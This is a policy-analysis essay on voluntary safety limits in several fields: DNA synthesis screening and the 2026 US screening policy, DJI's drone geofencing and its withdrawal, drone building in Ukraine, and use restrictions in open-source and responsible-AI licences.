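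Tucker found the two codes almost identical in content. They differed mainly in who had written them. The IASB had let any interested company take part, while the five IGSC companies had negotiated in secret. Smaller suppliers worried that they would have no say in later changes.

### Why the cheaper check lost

Tucker argued that competition would not favor the cheaper rule in gene synthesis, even though a company that drops human review saves money while its rivals protect the industry's reputation. Screening cost little compared with the rest of the business, so dropping it would not let a company cut its prices much, and too few customers wanted to avoid screening for a supplier to survive on their orders alone.

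Large buyers also cared about screening. The drug company AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to follow screening guidelines. Fear of lawsuits gave suppliers another reason to follow an accepted standard. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer who helped write the IASB code, said that screening was not voluntary if companies had to do it to compete.

Companies that settled on a visibly weak rule also risked having the government impose a stricter one. A federal advisory board had recommended compulsory screening in 2006, and by 2009 officials were drafting guidance.

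Having few large suppliers probably made it easier to agree on the details, but it does not explain why the stricter rule won, because the market was just as concentrated in the summer, when its two largest companies proposed the weaker one. No one measured how much customers, lawsuits and officials each contributed to the outcome, so Tucker's account is an informed judgement about a single case.

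Within weeks, the government's draft guidance of November 2009 created another opportunity to weaken the rule by recommending a simpler check, mainly for pathogens already under legal control. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that some companies would switch to the cheaper method and that the rest would follow to stay competitive. The final guidance, issued that October, still concentrated on controlled pathogens, but the IGSC did not lower its protocol to match. In *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017) reported that the IGSC's procedures still went further than the guidance.

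In 2017 the consortium tightened its rules, requiring yearly updates to its shared pathogen database and limiting sales of pathogen sequences to genuine research organisations. Its membership had risen from five to 11 by then, so growth had not weakened the written rules.

### Eighty per cent of capacity, orders or companies

The IGSC's founders said they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* carried the announcement with the words "according to the companies". The day after the launch, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) reported the figure as an 80% share of the market. The share of what companies sell can differ widely from the share of what they could make if some factories stand idle.

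Estimates of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's (IGSC) market share have hardly changed from the initial figure of about 80%. DiEuliis and colleagues credited its 11 members in 2017 with 80% of the market. In *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018), the IGSC said that it had "grown to represent approximately 80%" of world capacity. By 2026 it had 36 members and still about 80% of the global market, according to the legal article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Stähler, the IASB's chairman, gave a higher figure in *Verhaltenskodixes und Risikominimierung in der Privatwirtschaft und bei der Gensynthese* (2013), telling the German Ethics Council that codes of conduct covered at least 13 companies and more than 90% of world production.

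The 80% may have been correct each time, if new members kept pace with growth elsewhere, but the consortium's announcements give no calculation. Later writers mostly repeat the number. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) attributes it to the IGSC and says that nobody knows what share of commercial DNA is screened. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that members have "the majority" of capacity.

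The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, inferred from the 80% figure that about one order in five goes unscreened. This inference holds only if members and outsiders receive orders of similar value and no outsider screens. The true share would be smaller because some outsiders do screen, but it could be larger if outsiders mostly take small orders.

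The IGSC's share of companies is much lower than its share of capacity. Tucker put the number of companies making gene-length DNA at about 50 in 2010, so the IGSC's five founders were about 10% of them. IFP puts the number at roughly 200 in 2026. The consortium's 36 members would be at most 18% of those, since some members only make machines. The two estimates may define a supplier differently, but they suggest that the number of companies outside the consortium has risen from about 45 to at least 164. That number matters more than the consortium's share of capacity when one supplier's failure is enough to cause harm.

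### Falling prices and human reviewers

Tucker's argument that companies gained little by skipping the checks relied on 2010 prices, and DNA has since become much cheaper. DiEuliis and colleagues warned in 2017 that screening costs had stayed roughly constant while prices fell, so screening made up a growing share of each company's costs. Most of the cost of checking sequences came from ambiguous matches, which a trained person has to judge.

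Checking customers also takes staff time. IFP cites a study in which vetting one customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with the help of AI. It puts the price of a typical gene order at $70 to $210. If a supplier makes a 10% profit before vetting and each customer orders only once, it has $7 to $21 per customer to cover the cost of vetting.

| Price of the order | Profit with no check | Profit after a human check | Profit after an AI-assisted check |
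|---|---|---|---|
| $210 | $21.00 | $6.96 | $19.82 |
| $140 | $14.00 | −$0.04 | $12.82 |
| $70 | $7.00 | −$7.04 | $5.82 |

On a $210 order, a human check takes two-thirds of the profit. On a $70 order, it turns a $7 profit into a loss of about the same size, while a rival that skips the check can keep the $7 or use it to charge less. If each customer places ten orders after one human check, the cost falls to about $1.40 an order, and the supplier still earns $5.60 on a $70 sale. Newcomers should therefore find the checks hardest to afford, because nearly all their customers are new.

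Suppliers describe the cost of screening as noticeable but bearable. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) contacted 56 organisations in the DNA business and got answers from 18. Three of the companies with their own screening systems said the cost was not too high. The other established IGSC members said they noticed it, and several named reviewers' time as the largest part. Many thought it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous. But 14 of the 18 respondents were IGSC members, and companies that screen carefully were probably the most willing to talk about it.

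Gammack, who runs the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip screening "may win the order".

AI could make vetting cheap again, and free software for checking sequences already exists. Even so, a supplier gains little from checking. IFP points out that investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to the company that made it, so most of the benefit goes to the public.

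### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Each laboratory that buys one becomes a capable producer without having to start a company or win customers. Tucker predicted in 2010 that machines able to make accurate gene-length DNA would probably arrive within a decade and reduce the value of screening by suppliers. In 2013 Stähler already regarded research institutes with their own synthesis services as the gap in the industry's codes.

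IFP says that few laboratory DNA synthesizers are in use so far, but that they are on course to make longer sequences and become more common. If 200 suppliers all screened their orders and 1,000 laboratories used synthesizers without screening, the suppliers might still make nearly all the world's synthetic DNA, but only 17% of producers would be screening.

Manufacturers could prevent much of this by building machines that will not make a sequence until a screening service approves it. Screening would then depend on a limited number of manufacturers instead of every laboratory. The check would fail if owners could switch it off, and older machines would not have it. IFP argues that adding such controls now would be far easier than altering thousands of machines later. But Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that they knew of nobody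 working full time on the problem as of November 2026.

### The MIT test orders

Membership figures show which companies have promised to screen orders, but not whether the screening works. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that tested the screening with the FBI's approval. The team ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, for a customer with no good reason to have it. Esvelt told a US Senate committee that 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped the DNA (Esvelt, 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

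The testimony does not give separate results for IGSC members, but 12 of the 13 members tested reportedly shipped. If so, 24 of the 25 outsiders also shipped, and the difference between 92% of members and 96% of outsiders is too small to be meaningful in a test of this size. Membership would then have made almost no difference, much as joining a self-regulation program made little difference to pollution from chemical plants. Recruiting every outsider into the IGSC would therefore not have solved the problem.

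Nobody ran the same test in 2009, so the result does not show that screening got worse as the industry grew. The *Guardian*'s 2006 purchase shows that screening was patchy before the common rules existed, but it was a single order for a short strand, and suppliers seldom screened short strands at the time.

There is better evidence that the standard was weak from the start. Neither code began with a working system of outside tests. The IASB had considered sending its members fake orders and awarding a seal of approval to those that screened properly. In 2013 Stähler still listed such a seal among the industry's needs. A decade later, only seven of the organisations Kane and Parker interviewed evaluated their own screening regularly or at random, and very few had a defined procedure for reporting suspicious orders to the police.

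The same interviews give little support to the idea that newcomers lowered standards. Four of the respondents were still setting up their synthesis business or their screening, and on average they planned to screen shorter sequences than the established companies did. But all four belonged to the IGSC, so their answers are not evidence about newcomers outside it.

Falling prices may still have weakened an already weak standard by leaving companies less money for reviewers. Finding out would require testing the same suppliers repeatedly over several years. IFP says that experts "hotly debated" the method of a 2025 study with similar findings, but that unpublished tests support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. IFP's writers worked on one of those tests and reviewed two others. Outsiders can't check the results because the organisers kept them private to avoid revealing weaknesses.

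Providers generally reply that they need enforceable rules. Esvelt told the senators that the suppliers had broken no law, that the IGSC had itself asked Congress for regulation, and that nobody tells companies which researchers and projects are legitimate. Gammack wants a single national standard with audits and penalties, because one company's failure can undo everyone else's work. Companies that already screen would also benefit commercially from a law that imposed the same costs on their rivals, which is a reason to examine the details of their proposals but doesn't make them wrong about the problem.

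### A target of 80% of companies

In June 2026 IFP proposed that more than 80% of the companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers by 2030. This target is far more demanding than the IGSC's 80%, because it counts companies instead of capacity. Of roughly 200 gene suppliers, about 160 would have to screen. Under the plan, 90% of providers should also recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and honest customers should still get DNA cheaply. It should also be hard for a would-be attacker to tell which companies don't screen.

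According to the plan, screening is still useful when one supplier is careless, because an attacker who can't identify that supplier has to risk approaching one that will refuse the order and call the police. Some attackers will be caught, and others may never try. The biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande helped model this as a series of steps, in which an attacker may give up, find a company that doesn't screen, slip past one that does, or be refused and try again. In the model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50–60%.

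A simpler calculation shows why reporting matters. Suppose an attacker approaches companies at random, and those that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders. After each refusal, the police stop the attacker with probability r; otherwise, the attacker tries again. If a share c of companies screen, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability (1 − 0.9c) / (1 − 0.9c(1 − r)).

| Companies that screen | Attacker succeeds if police act on half of refusals | Attacker succeeds if police act on one in ten |
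|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

At 80% coverage, the attacker succeeds less than half the time if the police stop half of those refused, and four times in five if they stop only one in ten. Suppliers have poor reporting procedures, so the second column may be closer to present conditions. If the attacker knows of even one company that doesn't screen, the chance of success is 100% in every row but the last. The calculation leaves out people who are too frightened to try, so it understates the benefit of screening.

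IFP cites LoJack, a concealed radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars, as evidence that hidden protection can work even when few targets have it. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a thief who stole a protected car led the police to it, while a DNA buyer whose order is refused may face no investigation. The IGSC's website also identifies its members, so DNA suppliers are easier to tell apart than parked cars with and without a hidden transmitter.

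Secrecy also conflicts with customer pressure, which helped the stricter rule win in 2009. A customer such as AstraZeneca must know which suppliers screen in order to favour them, but a public seal of approval would give attackers the same information. IFP therefore prefers national laws, under which an attacker would have to assume that any company in the country might screen.

China has 33% of gene-length suppliers, the United States 25% and the European Union 11%. If all three required screening by law and every supplier there complied, 69% of these suppliers would screen. Reaching 80% would then take about a third of the remaining suppliers. The market for short strands would be harder to cover because it has up to five times as many manufacturers.

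IFP describes 80% as a target rather than a safety threshold. Its usefulness depends on suppliers being able to refuse and report a buyer, so it may not apply to AI models that anyone can download. Even for DNA, Monrad and colleagues accept that new laboratory techniques and more capable AI could make screening less robust than they had hoped.

### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. The requirements will come in gradually and apply in full from October 2027.

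To gain approval, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more units, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, will set the standards and test the screening services. The previous framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they screened. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

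Federal research funding gives the US government considerable influence over DNA suppliers. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found that federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American customers for gene-length DNA. This influence can extend to suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

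The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding, so a supplier that serves only private customers can carry on without screening. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA"), reports several experts' reactions. Esvelt welcomed the policy and hoped that suppliers would now screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that it leaves out the benchtop machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back or exchange. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

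The policy also partly conflicts with the condition that attackers must not know who screens. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Researchers need such a list to comply, but it also helps attackers narrow their search for a supplier that doesn't screen. Some uncertainty would remain, because an unlisted company might still screen.

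A law covering every supplier would reduce the problem, and several bills would move toward one. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, which would require screening by all companies that sell to American customers and add audits and test orders. The separate Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would have NIST develop technical standards. California's legislature has considered a similar screening requirement. In June 2026 the heads of several DNA suppliers and leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

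NTI wants Congress to merge the main Senate and House bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law early in its next term. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on 31 August and still in committee. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

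## The history of flight limits built into drones

The best-known safety limit on small drones came from a single company, DJI, the Chinese manufacturer that makes most of the world's civilian drones. In 2013 DJI began using geofencing, software that stops a drone from entering marked airspace, although no law required it. DJI started removing the limit in 2024 while it still dominated the market, which shows that a voluntary rule can end without many new producers appearing.

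### A fence made of software

As DJI's head of policy, Schulman (2017) explained the system to a US Senate committee in *Prepared Statement*. The drone finds its position by satellite and compares it with a stored map of sensitive places such as airports, prisons and nuclear power plants. The pilot gets a warning as the drone approaches one of them. If the drone gets closer, it overrides the pilot, stops and hovers. It won't take off if someone carries it inside the boundary.

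DJI says it added flight limits because regulators weren't ready for its drones. Adam Welsh, a later head of policy at DJI, told Hollister in *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying* that the company was the first to sell a drone that anyone could buy in a shop and fly within half an hour. DJI also had more to lose than its rivals. If a drone hit an airliner, it would probably be a DJI drone, and the company would take much of the blame. This resembles Olson's case of a company with so much at stake that it takes on the burden of restraint alone.

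Government pressure came later. In January 2015 a DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds. DJI then announced a mandatory update that closed the airspace around central Washington to its drones, as part of an extension of its no-fly zones to more than 10,000 airports, according to sUAS News' *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update* (2015). After several close calls near New York's Kennedy airport that summer, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled. A lawyer quoted by Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, thought the industry hoped its own measures might "hold off on draconian legislation".

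DJI opposed a legal requirement for built-in flight limits because many people had good reasons to fly in restricted places. For example, DJI's software stopped the airports department of Ventura County, California, from using a drone to inspect its own airports. In November 2015, DJI announced a more flexible system that let users unlock some zones after verifying their account with a payment card or phone number (DJI, 2015). Washington and other national security sites stayed locked.

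### Whether rivals followed

DJI's American rival 3D Robotics added airspace maps in 2015, but they only informed the pilot, as Engadget's *3DR's Solo drone can update no-fly zones in real time* (2015) explains. In 2019, DJI called on all manufacturers to install geofencing. DJI's *Raising Standards* (2021) reported that none had done so and that several advertised their drones as easier to use or more capable because they lacked it. By then, an airport industry task force, a drone safety group and a Federal Aviation Administration advisory committee on which DJI had sat had all recommended geofencing.

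Other sources largely support DJI's account, although DJI had an interest in making its rivals look careless. "No geofence restrictions" had often been a selling point for Autel, another Chinese maker, according to DroneDJ's *Autel EVO II gets compulsory No-Fly Zone geofencing database* (2021). Autel added a map of no-fly zones that year, but in the United States the map only warned pilots. According to a reply in *Flying Parrot drone in restricted zone (airport)*, a thread on the French maker Parrot's developer forum, Parrot's drones did not check for restricted zones.

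Autel may have gone further later. An undated notice from the retailer Autelpilot, *Autel Drone is About To Update The Drone No-fly Zone*, announced that Autel's drones would not take off in some sensitive areas, to keep them out of violent conflicts. But an executive at the drone-detection company Dedrone, interviewed by Commercial UAV News about DJI's change, knew of no manufacturer other than DJI that had used geofencing.

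Geofencing therefore covered a tiny share of manufacturers but probably more than 70% of drones. It helped against accidental intrusions, because each careless pilot with a geofenced drone posed less danger. It was much less useful against deliberate intrusions, because an attacker could buy a brand without geofencing or, as Welsh pointed out, wrap the satellite receiver in foil so that the drone could not determine its location.

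### The withdrawal

DJI replaced the blocks with warnings, one region at a time.

| Start of change | Markets |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany |
| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
| January 2025 | Remaining EU countries, and the United States on 13 January |
| 17 November 2025 | All remaining markets, with agricultural drones following from December |

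Pilots in the former no-fly zones now see an alert and decide for themselves whether to continue. When DJI (2025) announced the last stage, it said it would also close its unlocking service in early 2026.

DJI mainly argued that the pilot, not the manufacturer, is responsible for obeying airspace rules. Welsh compared a drone to a Cessna, which doesn't stop its pilot from entering restricted airspace. DJI also pointed out that the international standard it had used to draw its zones around airports didn't always match national rules. In the United States, it replaced those zones with the FAA's own data.

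DJI (2025) also argued that Remote ID, a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, had made detection and enforcement much easier. American authorities had required it on most drones since early 2024.

DJI's most concrete complaint was about delay. Welsh estimated that about half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so a roof inspector there might need permission first from the FAA and then from DJI. The FAA's automated system could approve a flight almost instantly, but DJI's staff had to review each application by hand. They tried to answer within an hour, but firefighters and police sometimes couldn't wait that long. DJI's representatives knew of no death caused by a delay, but thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

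### The critics' reply

Schulman, who had led development of the 2015 system and had since left DJI, was one of the critics. In posts quoted by Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, Schulman wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and warned that the change could have an enormous effect, especially among pilots who knew little about airspace rules.

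The strength of that evidence is uncertain. In 2017 Schulman told the Senate that geofencing had surely done a lot of good, but that it would "always be unknowable" whether it had prevented an accident. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found that existing geofencing did little to deter unauthorised flights unless it imposed strict limits, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. This weakens the case for the old system as a whole, but suggests that the hard blocks, which DJI removed, were the part that worked.

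The critics have a stronger case about Remote ID, which helps police find a pilot after an intrusion but doesn't prevent the intrusion. Its signal reaches only about a mile, and Commercial UAV News reported that only half of drones complied as of April 2025. American rules also exempt many drones under 250 grams. Some of these broadcast anyway, but a careless pilot may be flying one that doesn't.

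Days before the American change, a small DJI drone hit an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. DJI's geofencing was still running at the time, though many reports treated the collision as proof that geofencing was needed. DJI had put a zone over the fires, but pilots could unlock it themselves, and a drone needed an internet connection to receive it. Moore's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* adds that the aircraft's path appears to have stayed outside the official restricted area, so even a perfect fence around that area might not have prevented the collision.

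Data collected since the change are inconclusive. The FAA publishes maps of height limits for some areas, and an FAA-funded study of Remote ID signals up to November 2025 found that 58% of the flights in those areas exceeded the limits. DroneXL (2026) links this to the loss of geofencing but gives no comparable earlier figure. DJI says there was "no evidence of increased risk" after the European change but has not published the data behind that statement.

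### Why a dominant company gave up its rule

A growing number of producers can't explain the withdrawal, because DJI had hardly any competition. Schulman put its share at over 70% of commercial drone operators in 2017. The Drone Girl's *DJI still dominates the 2025 drone market* (2025) gives 70–80% of the global civilian market, and Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* cites an estimate of 90% of the consumer market. The FAA-funded study found that DJI made more than 96% of the drones its sensors detected in the United States. DJI's share of all drones there is probably lower, because many home-built ones don't broadcast Remote ID.

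New law is a better explanation, at least for Europe. DJI began with countries whose official digital maps met existing technical standards, as one would expect if public rules were replacing a private one. New law explains the last stage less well. In November 2025 DJI changed all the remaining markets at once, citing consistency between countries, and did not say in its announcement that each country had Remote ID or good maps.

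The new laws restricted where pilots could fly and helped the police identify offenders, but they didn't require manufacturers to block flights. Hollister asked Welsh whether regulators had left geofencing voluntary because DJI already provided it on most drones. Welsh replied that this would have been a poor argument, since it would let other companies' drones fly anywhere, and suspected that regulators had realised how complicated a mandate would be. Without a geofencing rule, the FAA relies on penalties. It can fine a pilot up to $75,000 per violation, and since 2026 its policy has required legal action when a drone endangers the public or violates airspace restrictions.

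Many people suspected that DJI had removed geofencing in the United States as retaliation. In December 2024 Congress had set a one-year deadline for a security review, after which DJI would lose approval for new products if no agency had cleared it. The change also came ten days after the Commerce Department took a first step towards possible restrictions on Chinese drones. But DJI had started removing geofencing in Europe a year earlier, and it said it had planned the American change months before. The threat of a ban may still have made the company less willing to keep making concessions to win goodwill in Washington. Voluntary flight limits gave DJI little protection against a ban because American officials worried mainly about data security and Chinese influence.

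In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new foreign-made drones, though shops could still sell models it had already approved. In July 2026 it proposed banning the import and marketing of already approved drones from nine companies, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). The proposal would still let owners fly the drones they have.

The remaining explanation for removing the limits is that DJI was paying for a restriction its rivals lacked. Welsh said the burden of unlocking requests had been "growing exponentially", although saving money wasn't a focus of the decision. Asked who wanted the limits gone, Welsh mentioned mainly government users. He compared the limits to a car that won't go somewhere its driver has permission to enter, and suggested that drivers would switch brands.

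Commercial UAV News suggests that DJI may have been responding to the growth of Autel, Skydio and BRINC, whose drones had no such limits. Skydio made about 1% of the drones detected in the FAA-funded study, but it competes for business and government customers, who had the most reason to resent the delays. A company that limits its own products can lose sales even to a small rival if that rival appeals to the customers whom the limits annoy most.

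But rivals had already held this advantage for a decade, so it doesn't explain the timing by itself. Most plausibly, the limits became a greater burden as the number of users grew, while new laws gave DJI a respectable reason to drop them. If so, growth in the number of customers, rather than producers, strained the rule.

The case also shows a weakness of having one dominant producer, which is that a single company's decision can remove most of the industry's protection. Suppose each company has a 5% chance per year of dropping a safety limit. If ten companies of equal size have the limit and decide independently, the industry can expect to lose about 5% of its coverage in the first year, and a total loss that year is almost impossible. If one company makes everything, the expected loss is the same, but any loss is total. Over 12 years, roughly the time between DJI introducing its first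 geofences and withdrawing them worldwide, that company would have a 46% chance of dropping the limit.

### Home-built drones and the Ukrainian makers

Anyone with some skill can build a small drone from motors, a frame, a battery, a radio and a circuit board that runs free flight-control software. ArduPilot, one of the best-known open-source flight programs, can steer a drone along a planned route. It also includes geofencing, but the owner sets the boundary and can switch it off. DJI could send new limits to most of the world's consumer drones in a software update, but no company can do that for drones built from parts.

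The war in Ukraine turned this hobby into an industry. Ukrainian officials counted seven domestic drone makers before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, more than 200 by the end of 2023 and about 500 by 2025. The counts are rough because they mix large factories with small workshops, and officials had reason to advertise the growth. Many of these companies make first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from a camera on the aircraft. A basic one costs around $400 to $500, so a workshop can start production with little money.

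Detection figures show the same trend. Dedrone monitors drones in conflict zones and other sensitive areas in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The Drone Girl reports that home-built drones made up 9.8% of Dedrone's detections in 2025, 4.3 times the figure for 2024. DJI still accounted for 83%. The sample is a poor guide to ordinary civilian flying, and it can miss drones controlled by fibre-optic cable, which need no radio link.

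The number of drone makers in Ukraine grew rapidly, but this didn't weaken a common rule, because the new makers had never promised to block flights over airports or to keep weapons off their drones. They were supplying an army that wanted to fly over Russian bases. The growth came from the Ukrainian government's huge purchases as well as from cheap parts. The figures show how quickly producers outside any voluntary limit can multiply once there is demand, because designs, software and parts are already available.

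### Attempts to keep drones out of the war

In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to block the drones that Russian forces were using. DJI replied that it could geofence the whole country, but that this would also affect Ukraine's own DJI drones. The software restricted drones based on their location, regardless of which side was flying them.

The next month DJI suspended its business in both Russia and Ukraine, saying it wanted to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat. This ended direct sales, but resellers and volunteers could still buy drones in other countries and carry them in. In January 2025, nearly three years later, Hunterbrook Media described DJI's Mavic 3 Pro as heavily used in Ukraine for reconnaissance and bombing, and noted that anyone could buy the same model in an American electronics shop. The halt may have raised prices or slowed deliveries,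 but it failed to keep DJI drones off the battlefield because DJI, despite its large market share, had little control over a product that customers could resell.

ArduPilot's developers had even less control. In their code of conduct, they promise not to knowingly support or facilitate turning systems that use ArduPilot into weapons. They can refuse to help a weapons maker, but an open-source licence cannot forbid particular uses, so the weapons maker can still download and alter the program. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian military airfields with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country. Video of the operation showed ArduPilot on the operators' screens, and Chris Anderson, a co-founder of the project, publicly recognised it.

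The developers' refusal to answer questions may matter more to an amateur who needs advice than to an army with its own engineers. Nobody has measured how many people it has deterred. In Ukraine, hundreds of companies were already learning from one another, so a few volunteers' refusal was unlikely to stop many of them.

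## The history of use restrictions in open-source software

ArduPilot's developers could not stop armies from using their flight software because they had released it as open source. An open-source licence lets anyone read a program's code, change it and pass it on. Developers keep their copyright, but permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than preserving the original copyright notice.

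Anyone who dislikes a project's direction can fork it, which means copying the code and developing it separately. A new producer can copy the finished program in seconds, so starting takes almost no effort or money. Maintaining a fork takes more work, because someone has to fix bugs and security holes for years, but that doesn't deter a person who needs only the current version.

Forks make new restrictions hard to impose. In August 2023 HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a program for setting up cloud servers, to stop companies from selling competing services based on it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 140 companies had moved to a fork called OpenTofu within six weeks. HashiCorp could restrict only new versions, and the fork started from code under the old licence.

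### "Good, not Evil"

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* sets the conditions for calling a licence open source. The licence must not exclude any person, group or field of activity. It may warn users about a country's export restrictions, but it may not include those restrictions in its own terms. The stated aim is to let the widest range of people contribute.

In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford took the MIT licence and added a sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Wikipedia's *Douglas Crockford* traces the wording to President George W. Bush's war on "evildoers". The clause became well known because Crockford also applied it to code for JSON, a widely used format for exchanging data.

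The JSON licence's "Good, not Evil" clause mostly troubled people who took licences seriously, and probably not anyone planning real harm. In 2009 Google's code-hosting site refused to host a program that carried it. TLDRLegal's *The JSON License* notes that the Free Software Foundation considers the licence non-free. The Apache Software Foundation accepted the licence for years because it considered the clause "clearly a joke", then barred it in 2016. According to the software-auditing company Black Duck, Apache worried that other organisations' lawyers might not get the joke. Meeker (2019), in *Good and not Evil*, recalls years of questions from legal clients about what to do.

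Open source therefore has gatekeepers, but they oppose limits on use. Apache's projects and some versions of the Linux operating system exclude code with such limits, and users can often find a substitute. The developers of Trac, a project-management program, replaced their JSON code in less than two months.

The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke made a more serious attempt in 2019 with the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights. The Organization for Ethical Source, which Ehmke co-founded, argues that traditional open source wrongly treats technology as neutral while corporations, governments and armies use it. Critics reply that the licence does not meet the Open Source Definition and is hard to comply with, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) explains.

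Supporters count hundreds of projects that use the Hippocratic License, and The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* describes the adoption of such licences as relatively limited. Yet Built In's *Is Your Open-Source Code Fueling Human Rights Abuses?* reports that hundreds of thousands of projects have adopted another of Ehmke's texts, the Contributor Covenant, a code of conduct for people who work on a project together. A project can expel a contributor who harasses others, but it can't take a program back from a stranger who has downloaded it.

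### Responsible-AI licences

AI developers revived the idea with responsible-AI licences, which let people download and alter a model but forbid certain uses, such as harassment or disinformation. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted these licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025).

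| Date | Share of licensed models | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 1% | 209 |
| January 2023 | 10% | 4,035 |
| January 2024 | 24% | 41,700 |
| 2025 | 12% | about 79,000 |

The last number is based on the assumption that the 12% is a share of the roughly 650,000 models that had a licence. If so, the number of models under such licences nearly doubled after January 2024 while their share halved. The 2025 study also used a broader definition, so the real fall may have been steeper. Much of the early growth probably came from variants of one image generator, Stable Diffusion, whose licence required people to pass on its restrictions.

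Restrictions are somewhat more common among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 21% cited an acceptable-use policy, while 61% had permissive licences. Another 19% were Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba had published a usage policy for these models but did not mention it in their documentation or licences. Most of them carried Apache 2.0, which already grants broad rights to use the model.

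Many restrictions disappear when someone builds on a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared about 320,000 altered models with the models they came from. About 85% kept the same licence, but when the licence changed, it usually became less restrictive. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass on its terms, yet its most common replacements were the more permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences.

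The losses are much greater when developers put a model into an application. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 4.2% of these steps preserved an AI licence that restricted use. For StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 of 321 applications with a known licence had dropped its terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier study by the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a survival rate of 0.4%.

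These figures show which licences developers chose and don't measure whether anyone broke the use restrictions. A recipe app that runs on StarCoder doesn't break a ban on surveillance just because its developer released it under the MIT licence. But a developer who copies the app may never learn that the ban exists.

Developers rarely enforce use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that, as of December 2024, no model developer had sought damages or a court order over its terms of use. Some had suspended users' accounts, which works only when people use the model through the company's own service. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and without copyright there may be nothing to license. A contract could still bind the person who accepted it, but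 not a third party who got a copy elsewhere.

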